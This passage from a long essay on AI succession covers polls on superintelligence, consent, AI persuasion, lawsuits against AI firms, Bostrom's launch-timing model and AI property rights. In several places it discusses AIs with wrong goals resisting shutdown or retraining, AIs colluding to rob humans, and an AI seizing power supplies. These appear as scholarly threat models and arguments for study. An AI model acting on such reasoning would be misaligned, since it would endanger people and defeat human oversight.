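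In the questions closest to succession, respondents rated reasons against developing superhuman AI. 65% thought that it might replace human decision-making was a good reason, and 66% thought the same of possible human extinction. By this measure, people dislike PENSION about as much as extinction, but the measure is crude because it records whether something counts as a reason, not how strong the reason is.

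Better-informed people were more worried. Of those who scored highest on a test of what AI can already do, 75% objected to the replacement of human decision-making, compared with 49% of those who scored lowest. This counts against the idea that more information will produce consent, although the test included questions about whether AI can deceive people or resist being shut down, so it partly measured awareness of the risks. People who worked in AI were more enthusiastic, and 52% of them supported unrestricted development.

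Newer polls had similar results. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that in September 2026, 58% of 1,000 registered voters opposed companies building AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything, and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 86% of 1,007 likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), eight in ten of the 2,140 adults surveyed said that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government.

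Support for stopping AI development depends on what other options a poll offers. Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, and 68% supported it while 25% opposed it, according to Common Dreams. But when Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered four options, only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, another September 2026 poll, also found that Americans would rather slow AI than stop it.

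Some people would hand over a good deal of control to an AI. Beliefnet describes a survey in which 41% of young US voters supported giving an advanced AI control over most public policy decisions, while 49% were strongly opposed. In the same survey, 35% supported letting an AI control the world's largest militaries. That question gave reducing deaths from war as the purpose and mentioned no danger, which probably raised support. Still, PENSION seems to have some supporters, who may be thinking of an AI that people could dismiss.

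None of these surveys asked whether people would accept AI heirs if everyone alive could live out their lives in comfort. Americans are also only about 4% of the world's population. The polls are good evidence that most Americans have not agreed to a race to superintelligence, but weaker evidence about whether they would accept LAST GENERATION.

In the 2025 survey, 67% expected somebody to develop superhuman AI, although 64% did not want it under current conditions. Many people evidently expect something they would refuse if asked, and their acquiescence can easily be mistaken for consent.

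In October 2025, a public statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable and "strong public buy-in". The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* criticizes technology companies for proceeding without "broad public consent". More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates and political figures from the left and the right, had signed by the time CAIS published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The statement's preamble, reproduced in the blogger thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, lists economic obsolescence and disempowerment as concerns alongside extinction.

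"Buy-in" presumably means some form of majority consent, but the statement does not specify whose majority counts, how large it must be, or what would happen to those who still objected. An American majority could not consent for people in Nigeria or Indonesia, who would live with the same superintelligence. Public enthusiasm alone would not be enough to lift the ban, since both conditions must hold. Even meeting both would not be sufficient for losses that require the individual's own agreement.

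### When AI or an ideology shapes the answer

AIs may soon be able to help produce the public buy-in that the statement demands. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports a study in which an AI competed with 19 professional canvassers from a British firm, who had a median experience of about 10,000 conversations. The canvassers shifted people's attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and the AI shifted them by 5.9 points more. The AI was also better at getting people to give real money to charity.

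Persuasion does not always spoil consent. A patient persuaded by a surgeon's good explanation has consented to the surgery, but not one persuaded by a lie. The AI in the donation study did some explaining, such as giving concrete facts about what a donation would achieve. But people also rated it above the canvassers at stirring emotions, leading them from small commitments to larger ones, and making them expect to regret a refusal, which are methods that can work just as well for a bad cause.

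These experiments were about ordinary causes, and nobody knows whether an AI could persuade people to give up their place in the world. People could also use AI to turn others against succession. The worry is greatest when the AI, or the company that runs it, would benefit from people's consent. Courts are suspicious of a will that the main heir helped to write, and an AI that persuaded humanity to make it the heir would deserve at least as much suspicion. A vote would carry more weight if opponents had equally persuasive help and if people could reverse the decision after the persuasion had worn off.

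An ideology can have similar effects without anyone planning them. Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* sets aside whether successionism is true and asks why it might spread. Kulveit argues that it relieves painful tensions. People who build AI usually know the arguments that it could be disastrous, yet they want to think of themselves as good. Others feel sad about becoming obsolete, dread extinction or want to be on the winning side. Believing that AIs are our children and that their victory is inevitable lets builders see themselves as heroes and removes the need to grieve.

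Kulveit adds that AIs can now spread such ideas themselves. Some AI characters gain attention and resources from users by claiming to be conscious or by forming close bonds with them, and these characters often talk about partnership between humans and AIs. Commercial developers work against this because they want their products to seem harmless. Kulveit considers the overall effect unclear.

One commenter objected that it is bad form to explain opponents' psychology before answering their arguments, and that a very similar essay could explain the spread of concern about AI safety. Kulveit accepted part of this and mentioned having notes on how ideas of AI doom spread. The commenter is right that a comforting belief can still be true, but comfort matters when agreement is offered as consent. A man who sells his house because he believes a flood is certain has not made a free choice if the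 belief is false and the buyer encouraged it. People who accept AI heirs because they think there is no alternative are in a similar position if an alternative exists.

Outside influence on a person's values does not by itself cancel their consent. Everyone gets their values from somewhere, including from parents and schools, so if it did, nobody could consent to anything.

Kulveit also doubts that agreement would be enough. He writes that most people want their children to inherit the future, so the main ways to bring about succession are "force or trickery". He also says that people now alive have no moral right to make extinction-level decisions for all potential future humans, which would rule out even a unanimous LAST GENERATION. This claim is much harder to defend, because it implies that people who never come to exist can be wronged, and that people lose the freedom to remain childless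 if everyone uses it. More modestly, Kulveit suggests that humanity could become much wiser before deciding whether to hand anything over, so that nobody would have to guess what wiser people would want.

### The lawsuit to halt frontier AI

Some opponents of superintelligence have asked a court to intervene before anyone holds a vote. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to stop them from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The groups cite cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own warnings. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at one in four.

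Their legal case is about harm, and they do not claim that the public has a right to vote on its successors. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026), one plaintiff's announcement, emphasises bioweapons and cyberattacks. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the groups rely on California's law against unfair business practices and accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance. The groups also say they have had to divert resources from other work.

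But their complaint also challenges the companies' authority to decide. The plaintiffs write that no other industry may treat its development of products that "could kill us all" as "inevitable", or regulate itself while making them. This is close to the objection to Sutton, since a company that helps bring something about cannot excuse itself by saying it would have happened anyway.

The companies can fairly answer that four nonprofits and a judge do not represent the public either. A halt would also impose losses, including on patients who might have benefited from new medicines. In the 2025 survey, 83% of adults thought curing diseases was a good reason to develop AI at the level of human experts. An order against five American companies would not bind their rivals abroad.

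If the dispute is about how to share the risks and benefits of a useful technology, elected legislators have a better claim to settle it than a court does. But if the companies are putting people's lives at serious risk, the plaintiffs should not need majority support, since courts protect individuals from dangerous neighbours whether or not the rest of the street agrees.

Elected state governments have brought related cases. Florida has asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight other states want an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. After Florida's request, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had paused training its most capable models until they had more safeguards, and that rules should apply to the whole industry, "not just one company". The pause shows that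 a developer can stop, at least for a while, but OpenAI made that decision itself. If the companies win in court, they will remain free to make such decisions until legislators act, but a court victory would not mean that the public had consented.

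## Timing: faster change and longer lives

A pause in AI development gives people more time, which matters to the comparison with children because most parents die before the world has changed beyond recognition. Hanson thinks people may live to see such change whether or not anyone builds AI. He argued this in a reply to Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who had written about the dangers of machines far more intelligent than people. A later post, *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”*, reproduces the reply in full.

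Muehlhauser and Salamon warned of machines that would surpass people in manufacturing, science, charm and strategy, would have no need to bargain with them, and might destroy them incidentally. Hanson quoted this warning with "descendant" substituted for words like "machine", and argued that little in it depended on whether the successors were machines or human descendants. Human capacity has grown throughout history, and the growth sped up as foragers became farmers and farmers became industrial workers. Values have also changed, and did so faster when capacity grew faster. Since lives have not become shorter, each person now lives through more change in both. Older people will therefore increasingly share the world with younger people who are more capable than they are and whose values they dislike.

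In a 2014 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson wrote that longer lives and faster change could each cause this conflict without the other. He was less sure of a third possible cause, that people's values may become easier to change, through stronger advertising and schooling or by rewiring the brain. In his view, the AI takeover that people fear most is an extreme case in which a descendant's power grows very fast and its values shift easily.

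### How much change fits into one life

Suppose a person has L years left to live, and the world's capacity to produce things and get things done doubles every T years. The number of doublings that person will live through is

N = L / T

Someone with 45 years left to live in a world that doubles its capacity every 15 years will see three doublings, an eightfold increase. In a later post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson expected rates of technological and economic change to rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. A fiftyfold rise would cut the doubling time from 15 years to 0.3 years, or less than four months.

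| Situation | L (years) | T (years) | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's lifespan and pace | 45 | 15 | 3 |
| Twice as long to live, same pace | 90 | 15 | 6 |
| 1,400 years to live, same pace | 1,400 | 15 | 93 |
| Today's lifespan, change 50 times faster | 45 | 0.3 | 150 |

Ten human generations take about 300 years, which is enough time for 20 doublings at the slower pace. Those 20 doublings take six years at the faster pace, so a woman who is 60 when the acceleration begins would see ten generations' worth of growth by age 66.

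The formula is only a rough guide. The Earth would run out of materials long before all 150 doublings, which would multiply the world's capacity by about 10^45. A short burst of very fast change is easier to imagine. N also measures growth in the whole world's capacity, not how far the young outstrip the old. For example, an old man benefits from a new vaccine as much as the young woman who invented it, and probably more.

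The most important omission concerns values. Hanson's argument depends on values changing in step with capacity, and he says that over the last 100,000 years cultures have changed at rates roughly tracking technology and the economy. But both changed slowly compared with the example, and the pattern may not hold at fifty times the speed. People change their minds as adults, but values also change because new people grow up with different ones, and that takes about twenty years however fast the economy grows. No baby becomes an adult in six years, so the woman of 66 would still be living among much the same adults as before, though they would be richer and have stranger tools.

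If her successors are AIs, this limit disappears, because developers can retrain or replace an AI within months. Very fast change in values is therefore a much greater danger with AIs than with ordinary human children. Hanson could answer that brain rewiring would remove the limit for humans too, but brain rewiring is the trend he was least sure of.

### Whether human descendants would be any safer

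The post that reproduces Hanson's reply adds a short rebuttal. People could call even a computer virus their child, so someone who calls AIs descendants has to show that they resemble descendants in the ways that matter.

One commenter on the post said that younger humans often disagree with their elders but have rarely had both the power and the wish to exterminate them. Another thought that wanting to turn the Earth and its occupants into computer hardware would be a break from past value conflicts between human generations, most of which have been about things like which god to worship or whom to fight.

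Hanson is not persuaded that future humans are so much safer than AIs. Most of the readers he asked said they worried far more about AIs, because humans would still share more of our values, but he found that they could not explain much about why. He pointed out that their view implies human descendants will remain far less likely to kill earlier generations even when culture changes much faster than it does now, and he asked them how sure they were of that.

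Part of the explanation may be that humans share needs as well as values. Any human successor needs breathable air, farmland and a mild climate, so a world that suits the young will usually keep the old alive too. Children also spend many years depending on adults, and most become attached to them. An AI might not share these needs, and it might not become attached to humans unless its designers found a way to make that happen.

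Some historical evidence supports Hanson, though. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares people today with hunter-gatherers facing the spread of farming. Wars, slavery and population replacement wiped out whole hunter-gatherer cultures, and for their members this was the end of the world. In these cases, humans with greater capacity destroyed weaker humans who were alive at the same time.

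But the farmers who did this were mostly destroying other people's parents. Humans have generally treated their own elders well and weaker strangers much worse, so the danger from future humans or AIs depends on whether they still see us as family.

The post concludes that progress is worth the loss of the familiar world, as it was for our ancestors. But the hunter-gatherers who lost their world were not the people who later enjoyed the progress. Carlsmith warns against relying on the gratitude of those who came later, because nearly anyone is glad of whatever process created them. If humans accidentally produced a civilisation devoted to causing suffering, its members would also be glad that nobody had stopped it.

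### If human values drift too

Carlsmith takes Hanson's point about human values more seriously than his point about AI. Hanson argues that people should be less afraid of AI because, after ten generations or ten doublings of the economy, human descendants might build a world that we would find worthless even after careful reflection. Carlsmith replies that if this is true, anyone who wants the future to be good has a reason to control human values more.

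He is uncomfortable with this conclusion and doubts that the drift will be so bad. Hanson often says that our ancestors would be horrified by us, yet most people are glad that the ancient Greeks did not manage to make us more Greek. Carlsmith thinks the better question is whether the Greeks themselves would be glad if they understood our reasons. Aristotle, for example, defended slavery. If a patient explanation would have changed his mind, preventing abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. Change of this kind is no loss to the older generation. Hanson, however, thinks that reasoning has had little to do with how values change, and in that case the Greeks might have been right to try to stop us.

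Hanson uses the term "value totalitarians" for people who would hold back growth until they could control their descendants' values. He is wary of the power this would take, and compares it to brainwashing children so thoroughly that they can no longer question what they learned. Carlsmith answers that choosing which being to create differs from altering one that already exists. If someone diverts a rolling boulder from a button that will create Sally to one that will create Bill, they have not brainwashed Sally. The rebuttal to Hanson adds that developers cannot avoid such choices, since an AI hostile to people also got its values from the way developers built it.

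Carlsmith also separates the fear of a future with bad values from the fear that our successors will kill us. A grandmother who hates her grandchildren's politics suffers nothing like what the victims in TAKEOVER suffer, even if N is 150, as long as her grandchildren leave her alone. Hanson's argument therefore makes strong disagreement between living generations look likely with or without AI, but it does much less to show that displacement is equally likely in both cases.

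### If old people stop dying

Longer lives would cause a different problem, because succession, as in FAMILY, works only if the older generation eventually dies. In *Intimations of Immortality*, a lecture on life-extending treatments, the philosopher John Harris (2002) reports an estimate that people who no longer aged might live about 1,200 years on average. They would still die in accidents, wars and epidemics.

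If people lived 1,400 years on average, a population of 8 billion would have under 6 million deaths a year. To stay the same size, it could have only that many births, compared with about 130 million now, and people under thirty would make up roughly 2% of the population.

Harris thought it important to keep having new people, for their fresh ideas and for continued human development. He suggested that if turnover became too slow, the fairest course might be to contemplate "generational cleansing". A society would decide together how long each generation should live, help as many people as possible reach that age in good health, and then make sure they died to make room for others.

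Harris found it hard to see how anyone could justify the practice, and called killing people who want to go on living "terrible indeed". In *Immortal ethics*, Harris (2004) noted that he had chosen the term for its unpleasant associations. The press treated the idea as a warning, and Foresight Institute's *Immortality prevention described as "unlikely"* relays a Daily Telegraph report that doctors' successes might condemn the elderly to suicide or euthanasia.

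Harris mainly objects to the "fair innings" argument, which says that a person's claim to life-saving treatment ends after a fair share of life or a complete life, often set at seventy years. Nelson Mandela was over seventy when he left prison, so a strict limit would have ended his life before he finished his most important work. The argument also becomes harsher once people stop ageing. Doctors have used it, at most, to withhold treatment from people who would otherwise die, but people who no longer age will mostly go on living unless somebody kills them. Harris also discusses programming an embryo's cells to start ageing again after, say, a thousand years, which he compares to planting a slow poison.

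The bioethicist Leon Kass opposed life extension, arguing that a limited life is better than an endless one because mortality gives people engagement, seriousness, love of beauty and the chance to be noble. Harris answered that people who tire of tennis can take up something else, and that someone who gives up centuries of life for others is nobler than someone who gives up a few decades. A 2014 journal article, *Life extension and the burden of mortality*, concluded that Kass had offered no substantial argument against life extension.

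Bemis argues in *Death, Dying and Neglected Gardens* that Harris's case for immortality grows out of a fearful and isolated way of thinking about death. Bemis also draws on the philosopher John Hardwig's controversial idea of a "duty to die". But even if some old people have such a duty, it would not follow that others may enforce it, just as a person's duty to give to charity does not entitle a passer-by to take their money.

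Harris also lists milder measures. Governments could tax life-extending treatment, or let people have it only if they limit their number of children. In one scenario he mentions, people give up their extra years when their second child is born. Such a condition is fairer than BARRED BIRTHS, because adults could choose between a very long life and a larger family. But people who received the treatment as embryos would never have agreed to these terms. Harris raises the same objection to a scheme that would send long-lived people into dangerous jobs.

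Fresh ideas don't require anyone to die, though. Handing over positions can bring about much of the turnover that death does now, since a judge who will live for a thousand years can still leave the bench after twenty. Lifelong positions would need fixed terms, and people might have several careers. These changes would not bring back a world full of children, but they would address the worry that the same people might hold power for centuries.

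Longer lives also weaken the contrast between children and AIs, because children could no longer wait for their parents to die. Both children and AIs would have to share the world with the people already in it or push them aside. If people stopped ageing, an AI successor that promised to wait until everyone had died naturally would have to wait thousands of years.

### Whether waiting would avoid displacement

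If people go on ageing, waiting might seem to solve the problem, since AIs could take over after everyone now alive has died, just as later human generations will.

Current forecasts are for a much shorter delay. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within years rather than decades. His cofounder Shane Legg has long given a basic form of AGI about a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. About 98% of people now living will still be alive in three years, so if AGI arrives that soon, nearly all of them will be alive when it does.

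Both men help run a company that is trying to build AGI, and AGI might exist for a long time without displacing anyone. In a July 2026 interview with Wiblin, the philosopher Toby Ord argued that people consistently make big mistakes in thinking about when AGI will arrive. But even if the forecasts are twenty years too early, most people now alive would still be alive when AGI arrives.

Developers would have to wait about a century to spare almost everyone alive today from displacement. By then billions of other people would have been born, and the AIs would overlap with them instead. Waiting can prevent displacement altogether only if people stop having children and the AIs arrive after everyone has died, as in a case like LAST GENERATION.

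Delay could still help those later people. Researchers would have longer to make AI safe, and societies could agree on terms for a handover. People could also plan their lives knowing what was coming, which Marta, the engineer, could not do.

### Barnett on the cost of delay

Delaying AI also leads to deaths if AI would have cured people who die in the meantime. Barnett writes in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* that a decade's delay would mean nearly a billion deaths from disease and ageing that faster medical progress might have prevented.

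The philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that about 170,000 people die every day, which adds up to about 620 million in ten years. AI could probably prevent only some of those deaths, because some have causes that medicine cannot prevent, and AI would need time to develop treatments and get them to people. Still, even a tenth of 620 million would be a terrible loss.

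Barnett does not conclude that delay is always wrong. He would accept one year if it cut the risk of human extinction by ten percentage points, but not ten years for a single point. Simple arithmetic, counting only the 8 billion people now alive and assuming that AI would prevent every death, supports both judgements:

| Delay | Cut in extinction risk | Deaths while waiting | Expected deaths avoided |
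|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 points | 62 million | 800 million |
| 10 years | 1 point | 620 million | 80 million |

By this calculation, each year of waiting has to reduce the risk by about 0.8 points to be worthwhile. Barnett doubts that it would, because he thinks the risk of extinction is already very low and that aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer through wide use, as people found and fixed faults. This is a good argument for many technologies, because people survive to investigate failures such as air crashes. But if the first serious fault in an AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to fix it.

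He also notes that any AI powerful enough to exterminate humanity could probably cure ageing, so people who take the danger seriously should take the benefit seriously too. He seems right about what such an AI could do, but it might not use its power for medicine, and time spent on safety research might affect whether it does.

The arithmetic counts a death from cancer and a death caused by an AI as equal losses. They may be equal for the person who dies, but it matters morally who causes the death, as with the son who kills his father. Patients who die during a delay have a serious complaint if the delay achieves nothing, but nobody has taken their lives in the way the AIs in TAKEOVER would.

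### Bostrom's model of the best time to launch

Bostrom's paper is the most detailed attempt to weigh these harms. It considers only people who already exist, and mainly the length and quality of their lives. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. He rejects the comparison of superintelligence with Russian roulette because people who refuse to play are safe, whereas everyone now alive will die without some medical breakthrough.

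In the simplest version, people have 40 years left on average. A successful launch of superintelligence cures ageing and keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives them about 1,400 years. A failed launch kills everyone at once. If x is the chance of failure, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds whenever x is below about 97%, but that limit depends heavily on the assumption that success would bring a cure for ageing. If success gave people only 20 extra years, the limit would fall to 33%.

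People could also launch later, after making the technology safer. In the next version the risk starts at p and falls by a fixed percentage each year. Bostrom's formula for the best waiting time is

t = (1/r) × ln[ p(m + r) / (m − n) ]

Here m is the current yearly death rate (1/40), n is the yearly death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which the risk falls (about 0.105 for a 10% yearly fall). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice in the model is to launch at once.

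If the risk of catastrophe falls by 10% each year, people should stop waiting when it reaches about 19%, however high it was at first. Waiting another year would then cut the risk by about two percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die during that year, and most of them would otherwise have survived the launch and lived for centuries, so the loss would offset the gain.

Bostrom then adds some refinements. People may care less about the distant future, life after a successful launch may be better as well as longer, and an extra decade may be worth less to someone who already has centuries. With safety improving by 10% a year, the best waiting times are these:

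| Assumptions, each added to those above | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only years of life count | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Future years count 3% less for each year of delay | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life after launch is twice as good | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Extra years are worth less in a long life | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

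Slow progress on safety can shorten the best wait, because waiting then reduces the risk less. In the first version, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, it is best to launch immediately. If the risk falls by half each year, the best wait is about four years.

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. He therefore favours developing AGI quickly and then pausing before its full release, often for a few months or a year or two. He warns that a badly designed pause could push the work into secret or military programmes, or become a permanent ban.

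None of the waits in the table is long enough for people now alive to die before AI succeeds them, because the model counts a death from old age before the launch as a loss of more than a thousand years of life. Someone who fears displacement may instead see that death as the normal end of a life undisturbed by AI.

If medicine slowed ageing without the help of superintelligence, people could wait longer for safer AI. In Bostrom's example, people become confident that age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. They could then wait 50 years at less risk to themselves than they would face now by waiting ten. Longer lives would slow natural succession but give people more time to prepare for living with AIs.

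### What the model leaves out

Several commenters on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that existing people care about more than their own years of life. They argued that people want their children to have a future, and that most would be appalled to learn that humanity was about to become infertile, even if everyone alive could expect to be happy. Bostrom replied that governments do far more for current citizens than for future generations, and that philosophers often work out what follows from a view without endorsing it. He regards the view examined in the paper as one element of a more complex ethics, and the paper says it does not support any particular policy.

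Even a modest concern for posterity makes the recommended wait before launch much longer. One commenter changed the model so that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for all future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's formulas then give a wait of about eleven years instead of eight months, and the risk at launch falls from about 19% to 6%. Using an earlier model, Binder (2021) similarly found in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more.

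Another commenter pointed out that AI might make people's lives much worse without killing them, for instance if a few powerful people used it to dominate everyone else forever. The model allows only for success or death, so it can't represent PENSION or a dispossessed population that survives a takeover.

Another problem is that average life expectancy doesn't show how gains and losses are distributed. If a launch were certain to kill 97% of people and give 1,400 years to each of the rest, the average would rise from 40 years to 42. This would be an improvement under Bostrom's simplest calculation, which he presents only as a starting point. His later versions, in which extra centuries are worth less, are more cautious, but they still add up gains and losses across different people, a feature of utilitarianism that Rawls objected to.

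The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent. A heart patient chooses whether to have the operation, but superintelligence would affect everyone. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom does not discuss consent anywhere in his paper, and thinks this suggests a "shockingly elitist mindset". He thinks requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, but that a solid majority of the world's population should agree first. He suspects that few ordinary people would accept even a 1% risk of extinction in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000.

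A majority might also divide by age. Bostrom acknowledges that old, sick and poor people have more to gain from an early launch than people who are young and comfortable. Under his formula, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best launch date for a woman with five years left to live is today, while the best date for her granddaughter, who has sixty years left, is about thirteen years away. Bostrom notes that old people often care about their grandchildren and would wait longer for their sake, and that young people care about their grandparents and might favor an earlier launch to help them.

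## Overlap: living on in an economy run by AI

If superintelligence arrived and killed nobody, people would live beside far more capable successors for decades, or for centuries if AIs cured ageing. PENSION is the hopeful version of this future, in which humans live comfortably while AIs run everything. Retired people already live a little like this. They no longer work, but they mostly keep their homes and savings, and younger people run the economy that supports them. Moravec and Hanson both think humanity as a whole could retire, but they disagree about who would pay and what would make the payments secure.

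### Moravec's plan for a retired humanity

Moravec expected robots to be doing all the work by 2040. In a 1995 interview in Wired, which Elon University keeps in a database of predictions, he explained how people would live without jobs. He said industry already supports everyone who has retired, and as it grows more efficient people can retire earlier, until retirement "can begin at birth". A tax on corporations would pay for lifelong social security for everybody.

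The Futurist's *Robots* (1999), an article on Moravec's book *Robot*, describes a future in which fully automated corporations would compete to please human customers while mining asteroids and building factories in space. People would own these firms only nominally and would have more wealth, health and pleasure than ever before, although Moravec mused that they might also come to resemble pets or animals in a nature reserve.

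Moravec did not expect this comfort to continue without human effort. In another extract kept by Elon University, he calls designing the machines, and the corporate laws that control them, the most important thing humanity will ever do. Even if people do it well, he promises plenty only "for a while". In his account, a company goes out of business and leaves its robots in space with nobody in charge. The robots compete, improve and become what a third Elon University extract calls "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". The pension Moravec describes therefore lasts only as long as people can make the machines pay corporation tax.

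### Choosing a country to retire in

Hanson wants to rely on ordinary property law instead. In 2009 he compared living among very capable AIs to retiring abroad. Someone who moves abroad to work wants a country where people value her skills, but a retiree cares more about low prices, pleasant company and a low risk of theft. She does not need the locals to share her values as long as they respect her property. Hanson thinks people should look for the same thing in AIs. If AIs keep the peace with us by the same law they use among themselves, our savings should buy us a comfortable but not central place in a very rich world.

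People would need those savings because they could no longer live on wages. In *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth* (2016), Hanson expects robots eventually to do almost every job better than humans, so people would have to live on assets such as shares, patents and land. These should gain value about as fast as the economy grows, but people without enough assets, insurance or charity could starve. Unlike Moravec's scheme, which would pay everybody, Hanson's would pay only people who own something, and many people own very little.

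Hanson also wants courts to enforce retirement and inheritance contracts very strictly. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, he responds to the philosopher David Chalmers, whose ideal was AIs proven to always have benign values and to pass them on to any AIs they built. Hanson thinks contracts would be much easier to achieve than this. If the contracts are deeply rooted in legal practice, AIs should be reluctant to break them, because the AIs' own dealings would rest on the same practice.

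### Why AIs might keep a law that protects humans

The rest of society could rob and kill retired people today, and would save a lot of money by doing so. In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, Hanson suggests several reasons why it does not. Organising such a crime would take a lot of resources. Doing it to one group would make it easier to do to another, so everyone would fear being next. Old people also have friends and business partners throughout society, who would hear of the plan early and resist it. Affection and duty protect the old as well, but Hanson's argument does not depend on them. He sees no more reason for robots to exterminate us than for us to exterminate retirees, provided the robots gain power gradually, stay within the law and live among us.

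Without law, the strongest coalition takes what it likes from everyone else. Law changes this if a large majority commits in advance to defending anyone who is attacked. An AI that wanted to rob humans would then have to recruit a majority of the powerful without anyone reporting it, and those it approached would risk punishment for joining or even for keeping quiet. They would also have to consider that a majority willing to plunder one minority might later plunder them.

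One writer, who had at first found Hanson's view implausible, worked out when these two deterrents would restrain AIs far stronger than humans. Both depend on how many powerful agents there are, not on human nature or the strength of the potential victims. An AI stronger than everyone else combined would need no allies and could ignore the law. Three AIs that together held half the world's power could plot fairly easily. But with a great many powerful AIs, organising a majority against humans might be about as hard as organising one against pensioners is now.

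An obvious line between humans and AIs would weaken both deterrents. Each AI could guess which side the others would take, so they would have less need to plot together, which is risky. They could also treat robbing humans as a special case that threatened no AI. The writer therefore thought that people would be safer among many different kinds of AI, including mixtures of human and machine, and that separate laws for humans and AIs would be a terrible idea. Hanson similarly recommends in *Seek Peace, Not Values* that humans and AIs live intermingled and use the same institutions.

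Guive Assadi applies this reasoning to people whose work has become worthless. *The case for AI property rights* uses the example of Alaska, where property, excluding what the federal government owns, is worth roughly a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could amend the constitution and take it, and Alaska could not stop them. Assadi thinks they refrain mainly because nobody would trust property rights afterwards and the economy would collapse. AIs would have the same reason to leave human investors alone, even if those investors did nothing but collect dividends.

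Assadi wants AIs to own property too, so that they would have something to lose. In the AXRP podcast episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he said that owning property did not yet make sense for existing AIs and would suit only AIs whose desires persist across situations.

### Trade as a reason for peace

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, also argue for giving AIs property, but they rely on trade between AIs and humans. At present, companies own their AIs and may switch off or retrain any that turn out to have the wrong goals. A capable AI with such goals would therefore have a reason to resist, and humans would have a reason to act before it could. These invented numbers show the problem:

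| | Both keep the peace | One side attacks by surprise | Both attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | 50 each | 90 for the attacker, 0 for the victim | 20 each |
| Trade worth another 100 to each side | 150 each | 90 for the attacker, 0 for the victim | 20 each |

Without trade, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace to war. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. With trade, a side does best by keeping the peace if it expects the other to do the same, but by attacking if it expects an attack, so the two sides need some way to trust each other.

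Salib and Goldstein think the law could promote peace between humans and AIs by letting AIs make contracts, hold property and sue people who harm them, as companies already can. Millions of small deals would then make peace valuable and build trust. A promise never to switch AIs off would do much less, because only humans would be giving something up, and AIs would expect them to break the promise once it became inconvenient. Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs every human right. For example, they think a right to reproduce would be dangerous because AIs can copy themselves so easily.

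People can trade with AIs only if they have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that people still could, even if AIs became better at everything. In their comparison, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in earnings, so she pays an accountant $300 to do them more slowly. An AI might likewise hire people to look after its computers if it had more valuable uses for its chips. But this works only if humans don't use up whatever the AI is short of. If it were short of energy, which people also need, its best course would be to take the power supply and let humans "starve in the dark".

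Salib and Goldstein concede that their argument fails if human work becomes worthless to AIs. People could still sell land and other resources, but only until the AIs had bought what they wanted. In PENSION, humans do no useful work, so the first row of the table applies to them again. Salib and Goldstein note that foreign companies and non-citizens usually have secure contracts without a vote, because a government that taxed them too heavily would lose the benefits of their business. Pensioners would lack this protection because they would bring AIs no business.

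The destruction a war would cause might still protect humans. Suppose a war would destroy a fifth of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning the rest. Each could expect to end up with 40% of the original total, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gave each of them more than that. But an AI that could win quickly and with few losses would have no reason to bargain, so Salib and Goldstein suggest that humans might build a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs attacked.

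Otherwise, pensioners must rely on the AIs' need for law among themselves. In the example, an AI gains 40 by robbing humans instead of leaving them alone. If its dealings with other AIs are worth 1,000, it comes out ahead only if the robbery reduces that value by less than 4%. Hanson and Assadi expect a large reduction, whereas their critics think other AIs would hardly care.

### Whether law would bind those with the power

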